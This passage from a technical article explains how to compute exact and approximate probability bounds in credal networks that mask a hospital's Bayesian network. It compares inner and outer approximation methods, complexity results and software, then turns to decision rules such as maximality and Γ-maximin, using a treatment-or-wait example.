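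For the upper bound, the algorithm drops a pair if another pair's first part is no larger and its second part no smaller in every entry. The running example has eight pairs at S = 10. The pair (0.076, 0.176) has the smallest first part and the largest second part, so the algorithm drops the other seven, and the upper bound is 0.176/(0.076 + 0.176) = 0.697. In larger networks the algorithm drops pairs after every elimination, before their number grows further. The bound stays exact because a pair that is worse in every entry stays worse after any later multiplication or addition. In the worst case the algorithm cannot drop any pairs, and their number grows exponentially.

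The 2U algorithm, which Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon published in 1998, avoids this growth, but only for polytrees of yes/no variables. It is based on an older algorithm for Bayesian networks, in which each node sends its neighbours a summary of the information on its side of the graph. When the variables have only two values, each summary can be reduced to a single number, so an interval can represent a set of summaries. In a polytree, the summaries that reach a node come from separate parts of the graph and share no parameters, so the algorithm can optimise each one on its own.

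In the example, the disease node's own interval is 0.143 to 0.190. The test node sends it the ratio a/b, which is between 0.675/0.150 = 4.5 and 0.925/0.094 = 9.79. The lower bound is

1 / (1 + (1/0.143 − 1)/4.5) = 0.429

and the upper bound follows in the same way from 0.190 and 9.79.

Many medical networks don't qualify for 2U. If age affects both the disease and the test result, the arrows age → disease → test and age → test form a loop. A test with a third possible result, "unclear", also rules out 2U.

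### How hard the problem is

To compare the difficulty of problems, complexity theorists study questions with a yes or no answer. Here the question is whether the upper bound on a query exceeds a given number. Three classes of problems matter:

- NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the hardest of them.
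- PP contains problems that amount to counting, such as whether more than half of a huge number of cases meet a condition. Inference in a Bayesian network is a problem of this kind.
- NP^PP contains problems that a computer could solve by guessing a candidate and checking it with the help of a PP problem.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Computing exact bounds on a query in a credal network is NP^PP-complete in general. A candidate solution is a combination of corners of the credal sets, and checking it requires inference in the resulting Bayesian network.

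The problem is easier if the graph resembles a tree. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree has a treewidth of 1, and variable elimination has to handle larger tables as treewidth increases.

| Graph | Values per variable | Bayesian network | Credal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Any number | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Limited treewidth | Any number | Polynomial | NP-complete |
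| Polytree | Any number | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Polytree | Two | Polynomial | Polynomial (2U) |
| Tree | Two, but three for one variable | Polynomial | NP-hard |

The last row comes from *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2014). A single three-valued variable is enough to make inference hard even in a tree. For graphs of limited treewidth, *CREPO* (2021), a collection of test networks for credal algorithms, explains the contrast between the last two columns. In a Bayesian network, each elimination step combines the tables once, while in a credal network the algorithm has to repeat the step for every element of the sets.

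Da Rocha and Cozman had already shown that inference in polytrees is hard. Mauá and Cozman say that some early proofs in this area were sketchy or even flawed, and they date the first thorough analysis to 2005.

In some useful special cases, a computer can find exact bounds in polynomial time, however many values the variables have. One is bounding the probability of a disease that is the only parent of all the symptoms, when the symptoms have no other connections. Others are answering any query on a tree without evidence and bounding the probability of the current hidden state in a hidden Markov model, which describes a process observed only indirectly over time.

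The time needed to compute bounds also depends on how independence is defined. Mauá and colleagues note that bounds for trees take only polynomial time under epistemic irrelevance. These bounds are also valid for a masked network, because the strong extension lies inside the larger set that epistemic irrelevance allows. However, they can be wider than the exact bounds.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, so computing exact bounds may still be feasible for some networks. However, a hospital cannot assume that users who can query the unprotected network will also be able to compute exact bounds.

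### An approximation with a known error

Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon also turned their elimination algorithm into an approximation scheme. The user chooses a relative error r, and the algorithm returns a value between U/(1 + r) and U, where U is the exact upper bound. If the treewidth and the number of values per variable have fixed limits, the running time is polynomial in the size of the network and in 1/r. *Updating Credal Networks is Approximable in Polynomial Time* (2012) describes this as the first such scheme for credal networks.

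The scheme limits the number of pairs by merging those that are almost equal. For a network of m variables, it places the entries on a grid where each value is 1 + r/(4m) times the previous one, and keeps only one of the pairs whose entries fall into the same cells. With ten variables and r = 0.1, the factor is 1.0025. Errors multiply as the algorithm combines the m tables, so the total error from the numerator and denominator together is at most a factor of (1 + r/(4m))²ᵐ, which is less than 1 + r.

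The returned value never exceeds the exact upper bound, so it is an inner bound and does not provide the guarantee by itself. Multiplying it by 1 + r restores the guarantee. At S = 10 and r = 0.1, the algorithm would return a value between 0.634 and 0.697 for the running example, and multiplying by 1.1 would give a valid upper bound between 0.697 and 0.767.

Both limits are necessary unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time solution. With no limit on the number of values, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a maximum error, even for polytrees.

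"Polynomial" can also mislead, because the exponent in the proof is more than twice the number of entries in the largest intermediate table. For a 16-entry table, the exponent exceeds 32.

### Network sizes in practice

The 2011 paper compared the exact algorithm with integer programming on randomly generated networks with 10 to 30 variables and a treewidth of at most four. Each run had a limit of 12 hours and 2 GB of memory. The table shows some of the results, with the median time for the networks that the exact algorithm solved.

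| Graph | Variables | Values | Tables per variable | Solved by exact elimination | Median time | Solved by integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With loops | 10 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.04 seconds | 100% |
| With loops | 10 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 4 minutes | 3% |
| With loops | 20 | 2 | 2 | 95% | 2 minutes | 46% |
| With loops | 30 | 2 | 2 | 26% | 2.4 hours | 3% |
| Tree | 20 | 4 | 2 | 96% | 1.5 minutes | 13% |
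| Polytree | 20 | 4 | 4 | 6% | 5.7 hours | 36% |

Exact elimination was clearly better in most groups, although integer programming solved more of the polytrees in the last row. Mauá and colleagues suspected that numerical problems were holding back the integer programs. The approximation scheme, with r = 0.1, hardly helped. It solved nine of the 30 networks with 30 variables, instead of eight. Merging similar pairs takes time, and 12 hours may have been too short for the savings to show.

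These sizes are probably too optimistic for a hospital's release. The tested networks were extensively specified, so each variable had a list of at most 16 complete tables. The hospital's network has a separate interval in every row. A yes/no variable with three yes/no parents has eight rows, and choosing one end of each row's interval gives 2⁸ = 256 complete tables. But the tests are from 2011, and computers and solvers have improved since. Mauá and Cozman wrote in 2020 that the available algorithms can handle practical problems, but that large credal networks still pose many challenges.

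*Branch and Bound Search for Exact MAP Inference in Credal Networks* (Marinescu, Cozman and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different query, the most probable combination of values given the evidence. With sets of distributions, "most probable" can mean two things. Maximax picks the combination with the highest upper probability, and maximin picks the one with the highest lower probability. If one combination has a probability between 0.2 and 0.6 and another between 0.3 and 0.5, maximax picks the first and maximin the second.

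Their algorithms, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, search the possible assignments depth-first. They split the problem into independent parts where the graph allows it, and use estimates from a simplified version of the problem to decide what to skip. The paper reports that they scale to large and complex networks, both random and realistic. An earlier paper, *Credal Marginal MAP* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2023), dealt with finding the most probable values of only some of the variables. It describes that task as extremely difficult because evaluating even one candidate requires exact sums over the corners of a complex joint set. Neither task produces bounds on a probability such as P(disease | positive), so solving them does not show that exact bounds are feasible for networks of the same size.

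### Evidence that may have probability zero

All of these calculations divide by the probability of the evidence. In an ordinary Bayesian network, a query has no answer if that probability is zero. In a credal network, the evidence can have probability zero in some of the distributions and a positive probability in others.

The imprecise Dirichlet model allows this whenever a count is zero, because the lower end of the interval, n/(N + S), is also zero. Suppose the hospital also recorded a rare gene variant that none of the 200 patients carry, and the graph has no arrows to or from it. At S = 10, the probability of the variant is between 0 and 10/210 (about 0.048). If a new patient carries the variant and tests positive, the lower probability of this evidence is zero. Two rules are common for handling this case.

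Regular conditioning ignores the distributions in which the evidence has probability zero. The variant is irrelevant to the disease in all the remaining networks, so the bounds on P(disease | positive, variant) are still 0.429 and 0.697. Natural conditioning, which comes from Walley's theory, gives vacuous bounds whenever the lower probability of the evidence is zero. The bounds are then 0 and 1, even though the only change is an added observation that is irrelevant according to the graph.

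For a masked network, regular conditioning is the better choice because it keeps the guarantee and can give narrower bounds. If the hidden network gives the evidence a positive probability, the rule keeps that network, so its answer lies within the bounds. If the hidden network gives the evidence probability zero, as it does for the gene variant, the query has no answer in that network and the guarantee still holds. The bounds of 0.429 and 0.697 still apply to any other network within the intervals that gives the variant a positive probability, including the population's network if it meets the conditions.

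Regular conditioning fails only if the evidence has probability zero in every distribution. This cannot happen if the hospital uses the imprecise Dirichlet model in every row, because the upper end of each interval is above zero.

Users need to know which rule their software follows. The credal elimination algorithm, as Mauá and Cozman present it, drops any pair in which both parts are zero, and the Charnes–Cooper program has no solution with P(positive) = 0, so both methods follow regular conditioning. The 2007 integer program assumes that the evidence has a positive probability. In their 2014 complexity paper, Mauá and colleagues accept any value as a solution when the lower probability of the evidence is zero, so the bounds can be 0 and 1. They also show that their hardness results hold even if every possible event has a positive lower probability.

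## Approximate algorithms and which of them keep the guarantee

Exact bounds can take too long to compute in a large network, so users often have to use approximate ones. Outer bounds keep the hospital's guarantee because they contain the exact interval, which contains the hidden network's answer. Inner bounds don't keep it, because they leave out part of the exact interval and the answer may be in that part.

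Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient with a positive test is more likely ill than healthy, so the threshold is 0.5. At S = 10, four calculations give these results.

| Calculation | P(disease \| positive) | Kind of bounds | Above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst end points | 0.429 to 0.697 | Exact | Don't know |
| Bounds on "ill and positive" divided by bounds on "positive" | 0.324 to 0.993 | Outer | Don't know |
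| Only P(disease) varies, test at its training estimates | 0.600 to 0.679 | Inner | Yes |
| Only P(disease) varies, test at the midpoints of its intervals | 0.522 to 0.606 | Inner | Yes |

The published intervals allow a network that gives 0.429, so a user can't conclude from them that the hidden network's answer is above 0.5, even though it is 0.614. The inner bounds in the third row look decisive only because they leave out 0.429. A user also couldn't calculate those bounds, because the training estimates are secret. Using the midpoints instead gives the last row, which excludes 0.614 and so breaks the guarantee.

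Outer bounds can only err by being too wide. At S = 1, the exact bounds are 0.592 and 0.624, while the division in the second row gives 0.569 and 0.649. If a treatment is worthwhile above 0.58, the exact bounds are enough to justify it, but the outer bounds are inconclusive because 0.58 falls between them.

### Interval propagation

Bjørnar Tessem published an outer method for polytrees, called A/R, in 1992. As in 2U, neighbouring nodes exchange messages, but the variables can have any number of values, and each message is a list with one interval per value. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* describes the main steps:

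1. Replace every credal set with an interval for each value.
2. At a node with several parents, multiply the intervals that arrive from them. This gives an interval for every combination of the parents' values.
3. To find the lower bound on one of the node's own values, give each combination its minimum probability. Then hand out the remaining probability, starting with the combinations that make the value least likely. For the upper bound, start at the other end.
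4. Combine the result with the messages from the node's children, and rescale so that the probabilities can add up to 1.

In the running example, this reproduces the exact bounds. The interval for "ill and positive" is 0.096 to 0.176, and the interval for "healthy and positive" is 0.076 to 0.129. For the lower bound, the rescaling pairs the lowest value of the first interval with the highest value of the second, which gives 0.096/(0.096 + 0.129) = 0.429.

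The method loses precision in step 2. Take the earlier pair of independent yes/no variables, each with a probability of "yes" between 0.3 and 0.6, and add a third variable that records whether they match. Multiplying the intervals gives:

| First variable | Second variable | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| Yes | No | 0.12 to 0.42 |
| No | Yes | 0.12 to 0.42 |
| No | No | 0.16 to 0.49 |

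The minimums add up to 0.49, which leaves 0.51 of the probability to assign. The two matching combinations can take all of it, so the upper bound on a match is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.51 = 0.76. The other two combinations can too, so the lower bound is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The exact bounds, 0.46 and 0.58, are much narrower because they are computed with the two variables independent, which the multiplied intervals no longer enforce.

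An improved version, A/R+, combines the corners of the parents' credal sets at each node and converts only the result into intervals. For the matching variable, it would try all four pairs of end points and find the exact bounds. Its inventors proved that its intervals are never wider than Tessem's and always contain the exact intervals. If a node has too many corners to combine, A/R+ uses Tessem's version at that node.

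They tested both versions on random networks with the same polytree structure. The error is the distance from the exact upper bound, divided by that bound.

| Values per variable | Corners per credal set | Networks | Mean error, A/R | Mean error, A/R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 30 | 38% | 3% |
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 15% | 1% |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 27% | 4% |

For another query on the same graph, the average interval width shrank much less, from 0.47 to 0.39 with three values and two corners. The exact interval lies inside both intervals, so some of that width must be real.

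### Outer bounds from belief functions

A more recent outer method uses mass functions, which can assign probability to a set of values without dividing it among them. The imprecise Dirichlet model fits this form well. At S = 10, the hospital's table for the disease assigns 0.143 to "ill" and 0.810 to "healthy", and leaves 0.048 unassigned. Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025), in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, give a formula for passing such a mass function along an arrow. The lower bound on P(positive) is

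0.143 × 0.675 + 0.810 × 0.094 + 0.048 × (0.675 × 0.094) = 0.176

To get the exact bound, we would multiply the unassigned 0.048 by the smaller of the two test probabilities, 0.094, rather than by their product. This gives a bound of 0.177. With the upper bounds included, the formula's interval is less than 2% wider than the exact one.

The formula doesn't give outer bounds for every mass function. In one of the paper's examples, a variable has four values, each with a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, and the lower bounds on the next event are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. A mass function that reproduces all four intervals gives a lower bound of 0.54, which is too high because the exact one is 0.52. Sangalli and colleagues prove that one standard way of converting intervals into mass functions avoids this problem. If a set of intervals doesn't allow this conversion, the user can widen them first.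 Intervals from the imprecise Dirichlet model always allow it, but intervals calculated further along a chain may not.

The method is fast, since the computation grows in proportion to the length of the chain and the cube of the number of values, but its intervals are wider than the exact ones. On random chains, the excess averaged 19% after one arrow with yes/no variables, and 60% with eight values. Using linear programming to choose a separate mass function for each query reduced the 60% to 32%. Over long chains, the excess settled at about 40% for yes/no variables, while with five values the simpler version's intervals were about twice as wide as the exact ones. Sangalli and colleagues conclude that the bounds are often too wide to be practical outside special cases such as yes/no chains. Their random intervals were typically much wider than a hospital's would be at S = 10, so the 2% above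 may be more representative of the first step in a masked network. But they also found that the simpler version did particularly badly over long chains of narrow intervals, because it had to widen them so often.

### Iterated linear programming

Antonucci, Polpo de Campos and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate credal network updating by linear programming with applications to decision making*, use a search that gives inner bounds. If all tables but one stay fixed, the query's numerator and denominator are both linear, so the Charnes–Cooper transformation turns it into an ordinary linear program. Mauá and Cozman describe the procedure:

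1. Pick a distribution from every local credal set, such as the one at its centre.
2. Free the distributions of one variable, keep the rest fixed, and solve the linear program.
3. Keep the solution and move on to the next variable.
4. Stop when no variable brings an improvement, or after a maximum number of rounds.

For the lower bound in the running example, the search starts from the midpoints of the three intervals, where P(disease | positive) is 0.567. Optimizing over the disease table alone lowers P(disease) to 0.143 and the answer to 0.522. Optimizing over the test's table next changes its two probabilities to 0.675 and 0.150 and lowers the answer to 0.429. Another round changes nothing, so two linear programs are enough to find the exact bound.

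The search can also get stuck. In the matching example, consider a search for the upper bound. If it starts with both probabilities at 0.45, it lowers one to 0.3 and then the other, and reaches the correct 0.58. If it starts with both at 0.6, lowering either one alone makes a match less likely, so it stops at 0.52. Using several starting points makes this less likely but can't rule it out. Every value the search visits is the answer of some network within the intervals, so the resulting bounds can be too narrow but never too wide, and the user has no way to tell whether they are too narrow.

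Rocchi and colleagues write that credal networks yield guaranteed bounds with "exact or approximate" algorithms, and cite this linear programming method as one of three references. The citation doesn't support the claim, because both Mauá and Cozman and the method's inventors call it an inner approximation. Antonucci, de Campos and colleagues (2013) warn in the conference version, *Approximating Credal Network Inferences by Linear Programming*, that a classifier based on the method might return only some of the optimal classes, although they found that this seldom happened. Cassio de Campos is an author of both the method and the privacy proposal, so the claim is probably loosely worded. It holds for integer programming, which the same sentence cites, if the solver runs to the end, and for approximate methods that give outer bounds.

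The measured errors are small. *CREPO* compares the method with exact credal variable elimination and introduces another inner method, k-reduction, which runs the exact algorithm but limits each set of intermediate results to k points. When a set is larger, the algorithm repeatedly replaces the two closest points with their midpoint until k are left. Each midpoint lies inside the original set, so the set can only shrink.

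| Method | Root mean square error | Speed-up over the exact algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated linear programming | 0.0058 | 32 times |
| k-reduction, k = 10 | 0.0011 | 87 times |
| k-reduction, k = 5 | 0.0045 | 147 times |

The error of 0.0058 is an average over networks with at most ten variables, and individual errors can be much larger. Widening the bounds by 0.0058 would therefore not restore the guarantee, even though an error of that size would hardly matter for the interval of 0.429 to 0.697.

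### Loopy 2U

The 2U algorithm is exact for polytrees of yes/no variables. In 2004 Jaime Ide and Fabio Cozman proposed using it on graphs with loops. Loopy 2U starts with the same messages, updates every node's messages with the 2U formulas, and repeats this until the intervals stop changing. Nobody has proved that the intervals always stop changing, but *Generalized Loopy 2U*, by Antonucci, Zaffalon and colleagues, reports that they did in every numerical test.

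Convergence doesn't make the result correct. Suppose all 200 patients took a second test with the same counts as the first, and the hospital adds a variable that is "yes" if both tests are positive. The arrows from the disease through each test to this variable form a loop. In the hidden network, the probability that both tests are positive is 0.15 × 0.9² + 0.85 × 0.1² = 0.13. In loopy 2U, the last node receives the interval 0.177 to 0.298 from each test and multiplies the two as if the tests were independent, even though ill patients tend to test positive on both.

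| | Probability that both tests are positive (S = 10) |
|---|---|
| Hidden network | 0.130 |
| Exact bounds | 0.073 to 0.181 |
| Loopy 2U | 0.031 to 0.089 |

The loopy interval is too low at both ends, so it is neither an outer nor an inner bound. It also excludes the hidden network's answer.

*Generalized Loopy 2U* extends loopy 2U to variables with more than two values. It adds a control variable for each variable to select a corner of its credal set, then rewrites every variable as a group of yes/no variables, like the digits of a binary number. This conversion is exact, so all the error comes from the loops. An older conversion without control variables enlarges the credal sets, which can only widen the bounds and so keeps the guarantee, but running loopy 2U afterwards removes it.

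The paper compares both versions with the local search from *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities*, a forerunner of iterated linear programming. It limits the local search to 20 iterations so that all methods take a similar amount of time. The table shows mean square errors for some of the networks. Insurance and Alarm are standard benchmark graphs.

| Network | Values / corners (maximum) | Generalized loopy 2U | Older conversion | Local search |
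|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random with loops, 10 variables | 4 / 2 | 0.0140 | 0.0181 | 0.0189 |
| Random with loops, 10 variables | 4 / 8 | 0.0125 | 0.0222 | 0.0027 |
| Random with loops, 25 variables | 4 / 4 | 0.0204 | 0.0303 | 0.0248 |
| Random polytree, 50 variables | 4 / 4 | 0.0221 | 0.0392 | 0.0145 |
| Insurance | 5 / 2 | 0.0117 | 0.0175 | 0.0055 |
| Alarm | 4 / 4 | 0.0239 | 0.0423 | 0.0331 |

Generalized loopy 2U was the most accurate in seven of the 13 settings tested, and the local search in the other six. If these figures are squared errors, loopy 2U's typical error was between 0.10 and 0.15, which is large for a probability. Its advantage is speed. Each round takes time roughly proportional to the size of the network, as long as the numbers of values, corners and parents stay small. The local search's time and memory use grows quickly with network size. Mauá and Cozman report that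 iterated linear programming was more accurate than generalized loopy 2U in preliminary experiments.

### Running an inner and an outer method together

Running both an inner and an outer method shows how far off each can be. If the inner method puts the upper bound at 0.68 and the outer method puts it at 0.72, the exact upper bound lies between the two.

Outer bounds that lie entirely above 0.5 prove that the hidden network's answer is above 0.5. Inner bounds that extend to both sides of 0.5 prove that the intervals don't settle the question, because they contain networks whose answers fall on either side. In the running example, the outer bounds of 0.324 and 0.993 and the inner bounds of 0.600 and 0.679 prove neither, because the exact lower bound could be anywhere from 0.324 to 0.600. Once iterated linear programming finds the network that gives 0.429, the doctor knows that "I don't know"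 is the correct answer and that a tighter outer method wouldn't help.

*Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* recommends this combination, with A/R+ for the outer bound and local search for the inner bound. On random polytrees of 20 variables, the gap between these bounds was usually about a tenth of the gap between A/R and local search. For one query whose exact answer was known, the inner bound was off by 0.2% and the outer bound by 1.5%.

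If the gap is still too wide, branch and bound can close it, using both methods during the search. Better outer bounds save a lot of time. On one polytree with three values per variable and three corners per credal set, the search took an average of 395 seconds with A/R and 17 seconds with A/R+ on 2003 computers.

Some methods produce both inner and outer bounds on their own. The approximation scheme for networks of limited treewidth does, because its maximum error is known. *Pseudo credal networks for inference with probability intervals* (Estrada Lugo, 2019) describes another method, which looks for the combinations of interval endpoints that optimise the probability of each value of the queried variable. It gives exact bounds when there is no evidence, and an inner and an outer approximation when there is.

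### Benchmarks and software

Research groups long tested their algorithms with their own programs and file formats, which made the results hard to compare. CREPO is a public collection of 378 random credal networks, released in 2021 to solve this problem. Each network comes with two queries, one with evidence and one without, chosen so that as much of the graph as possible affects the answer. The collection includes the exact results and those of iterated linear programming, and it stores every credal set both as a list of corners and as a list of constraints.

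The collection's networks have at most ten variables, each with two or three values, because its creators needed exact results quickly. They planned to add harder networks. Researchers can use the released version to show that an algorithm is accurate on small networks, but not on one with 50 variables, the largest size in Rocchi and colleagues' privacy experiments.

CREPO works with CREMA, a Java library for building and querying credal networks. In 2021 CREMA had two inference algorithms, exact credal variable elimination and iterated linear programming. A user whose network was too large for variable elimination would have had to switch to iterated linear programming and lose the guarantee.

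pyAgrum, the Python version of the C++ library aGrUM, is under active development. The source code of aGrUM's *CNLoopyPropagation_tpl.h*, in version 3.3.2, carries a copyright notice that runs to 2026. According to pyAgrum's *Credal Network* documentation, a single command, idmLearning(s), turns a network of counts into intervals with the imprecise Dirichlet model, so a hospital could produce its release with very little programming.

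Querying the release safely is harder. pyAgrum offers two inference engines, loopy propagation and Monte Carlo sampling, and the documentation doesn't indicate whether their results are inner or outer bounds. Loopy propagation has no guarantee on graphs with loops. Sampling draws ordinary networks from the credal sets and records the lowest and highest answers, so it gives inner bounds. A sampler that picks corners at random finds the lower bound of the running example in one draw out of eight, but if 20 intervals affect the answer, only about one draw in a million has all of them at the right end. The engine stops after a set time or number of iterations, or when its results are stable, and none of these conditions shows that the bounds are exact.

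The documentation also advises against the older conversion to yes/no variables, because it can make the bounds extremely imprecise, and suggests sampling instead. That is reasonable for someone who wants a good estimate of the bounds, but a user who relies on the hospital's guarantee is safer with bounds that are too wide than with bounds that may exclude the answer. They would probably have to program an outer method such as A/R+ themselves, or the hospital could supply one with the network.

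## Choosing an action when the answer is an interval

A doctor who queries the hospital's network usually has to decide something afterwards. Suppose a patient has tested positive, and the doctor can either treat now or wait. Treating a healthy patient is needless, and waiting with an ill one means missing the disease. Let a needless treatment cost 1, a missed disease cost M, and a correct decision cost nothing. If the patient is ill with probability p, the expected costs are

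- treat: 1 − p
- wait: M × p

With a single probability, the standard rule is to choose the action with the lower expected loss. If a missed disease is M times as bad as a needless treatment, that means treating when the probability of disease, p, is above the decision threshold of 1/(1 + M). At M = 1 the threshold is 0.5, so the hidden network's answer of 0.614 leads to treatment and the noisy network's 0.391 leads to waiting. At M = 4 the threshold falls to 0.2, and both answers lead to treatment.

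The credal network at S = 10 gives a probability between 0.429 and 0.697. At M = 1, some networks within the intervals favour treatment and others favour waiting, so expected cost no longer ranks the two actions. Picking one probability from the interval would be arbitrary, and the pick could determine which action the doctor takes. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an example with six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. Three of the bets are each best for some probability in that range.

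### Four decision rules

Several rules extend expected cost to a set of distributions. Most of the literature states them in terms of utility, where more is better. In terms of cost, they are:

- Interval dominance drops an action if its lowest expected cost is above the highest expected cost of some other action.
- Maximality drops an action if some other action has a lower expected cost under every distribution in the set.
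- E-admissibility keeps an action only if at least one distribution in the set makes it the best of all those available. The E stands for expectation.
- Γ-maximin picks the action whose highest expected cost is lowest. Γ is a symbol for the set of distributions, and "maximin" refers to maximising the minimum utility.

The first three rules can return several actions, while Γ-maximin returns one unless there is a tie. If the set contains only one distribution, all four reduce to choosing the action with the lowest expected cost.

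Troffaes proves how the rules are related. Every E-admissible action is maximal, because an action that is best under one distribution can't be worse than another action under all of them. Interval dominance keeps every maximal action. It rejects an action only if another action's highest expected loss is below its lowest, and then the rejected action is worse under every distribution, so it isn't maximal. The Γ-maximin action may not be E-admissible, but it is always maximal, because any action with a lower expected loss under every distribution would also have a lower worst case.

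### The treatment decision

At S = 10, the two actions have these expected costs.

| Cost of a missed disease | Action | Lowest expected cost | Highest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treat | 0.303 | 0.571 |
| 1 | Wait | 0.429 | 0.697 |
| 4 | Treat | 0.303 | 0.571 |
| 4 | Wait | 1.714 | 2.790 |

If the two mistakes have equal losses, the expected-loss ranges for treating and waiting overlap, so interval dominance keeps both actions. Maximality and E-admissibility also keep both, because treating has the lower expected loss when p is above 0.5 and waiting has the lower expected loss when p is below it. Γ-maximin selects treating because its worst expected loss is 0.571, compared with 0.697 for waiting.

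If missing the disease is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the highest expected loss from treating is far below the lowest expected loss from waiting, so every rule leads to treatment. The same interval that left the first decision open therefore settles this one. The quick outer bounds of 0.324 and 0.993 would also be enough, since both lie above 0.2, the probability above which treating has the lower expected loss.

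More generally, the interval determines the action whenever the threshold lies outside it. At S = 10, all four rules select treatment if a missed disease is more than 1.33 times as bad as a needless treatment, and waiting if it is less than 0.43 times as bad. Between these ratios, the first three rules allow both actions.

### A third option

Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two actions, but they can differ when there are more. Suppose the two mistakes again have equal losses, and the doctor can also order a biopsy. The biopsy always gives the right diagnosis, but its pain and delay count as a loss of 0.55 whether or not the patient is ill.

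| | Treat | Wait | Biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if ill | 0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Cost if healthy | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Expected cost at S = 10 | 0.303 to 0.571 | 0.429 to 0.697 | 0.55 |
| Interval dominance | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Maximality | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| E-admissibility | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Γ-maximin | Drop | Drop | Pick |

Treating has a lower expected loss than the biopsy if p is above 0.45, and waiting does if p is below 0.55. At least one of them is therefore better than the biopsy at every value of p, so the biopsy is not E-admissible. It is still maximal, because neither alternative is better than it over the whole interval from 0.429 to 0.697. It is also the Γ-maximin choice, because its expected loss of 0.55 is below the worst cases of the other two. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues,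 uses an example of the same form, with two opposite bets and a fixed payment.

Troffaes argues against keeping options like the biopsy. If the doctor tosses a fair coin to decide between treating and waiting, the expected loss is 0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p = 0.5 for every p. The coin toss beats the biopsy under every distribution, so both maximality and Γ-maximin would exclude the biopsy if coin tosses were allowed. No random mixture can beat an E-admissible action under every distribution. Schervish and colleagues show that maximality and E-admissibility always agree if the options include all random mixtures and the set of distributions is closed, as it is here.

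Few doctors would toss a coin to decide a patient's care, and without that option the case against the biopsy is weaker. A doctor who wants to choose the best action under the hidden network can still rule out the biopsy, because it isn't the best action under any network within the intervals. But there is a good reason to choose it if the doctor wants to limit the worst-case expected loss.

Interval dominance can keep an option that is worse than another at every probability in the interval. Suppose a weaker drug has a loss of 0.3 if the patient is ill and 0.9 if the patient is healthy. Its expected loss is between 0.482 and 0.643, which overlaps with the range for full treatment. But full treatment has a lower expected loss whenever p, the probability of illness, is above 0.25. The entire interval is above 0.25, so maximality drops the weaker drug. Interval dominance keeps the drug because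 it compares the drug's expected loss at p = 0.697 with the treatment's at p = 0.429, although no single network gives both probabilities.

### What each rule needs from the computer

In the treatment decision, the costs depend on a single yes/no variable, so a user can apply all four rules by hand once the bounds on p are known. With more complicated costs, the user has to bound the expected costs directly. If linear constraints define the set of distributions, the user can find each bound by solving a linear program. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2021) counts how many linear programs each rule needs.

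| Rule | Linear programs for n actions | For 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | n | 10 |
| Interval dominance | 2n − 1 | 19 |
| Maximality | n² − n | 90 |
| E-admissibility | n, each with about n extra constraints | 10 |

Maximality needs the most because it compares every action with every other. For E-admissibility, each program looks for a distribution that makes one particular action the best, and the extra constraints say that no other action is cheaper. Troffaes suggests running interval dominance first even if the user prefers a stricter rule, since it quickly removes actions that the stricter rule would drop anyway. (Interval dominance is less suitable for a series of decisions over time, because it doesn't work with dynamic programming, the usual shortcut for such problems.)

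The counts don't carry over directly to a credal network. Its strong extension consists of products and their averages, which involve non-linear constraints, and Nakharutai and colleagues explicitly exclude sets with such constraints. Cozman and Mauá consider how to choose the most probable value of a variable in a credal network. For this task, interval dominance and Γ-maximin need only the ordinary bounds on queries. Maximality needs a multilinear program with a different objective, because it requires bounds on the difference between two probabilities.

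E-admissibility is the most awkward criterion because the distribution that makes an action best may not be at a corner of the set. If the biopsy had a loss of 0.45 instead of 0.55, it would be the best action for p between 0.45 and 0.55. A user who tried only the end points would find waiting best at 0.429 and treating best at 0.697, and would wrongly drop the biopsy.

### One action or several

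Maximality and E-admissibility are the usual choices for cautious classifiers, according to *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* (2022), while Γ-maximin is used in distributionally robust methods. For a masked network, the rules that can return several actions have an advantage over Γ-maximin because they always keep the action the hidden network recommends. The hidden network lies within the intervals, so this action is best under at least one distribution in the set. E-admissibility therefore keeps it, as do the two more permissive rules. If only one action remains, it must be the one the hidden network recommends.

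Γ-maximin can switch from one action to another when only the width of the mask changes. At S = 100 the bounds on P(disease | positive) are 0.051 and 0.922. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the worst-case expected loss is 0.949 for treating and 0.922 for waiting, so Γ-maximin selects waiting. At S = 10 it selects treatment. The patient records are the same in both cases, and treatment is always the better choice under the hidden network. Widening the mask enlarges the set of distributions, which under the other three rules can add actions to the answer but never remove any.

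The main argument for always picking one action is that the doctor has to do something, and waiting is itself an action, so a rule that returns "treat or wait" doesn't help the doctor choose. Γ-maximin also guarantees a limit on the expected loss. At S = 10, the expected loss from treating is at most 0.571 under any network within the intervals, including the hidden one, and the limit for waiting is higher. Troffaes considers the rule appropriate for people who care only about the most pessimistic case. That focus seems more natural when the set describes what is known about the world than when the hospital has widened it on purpose.

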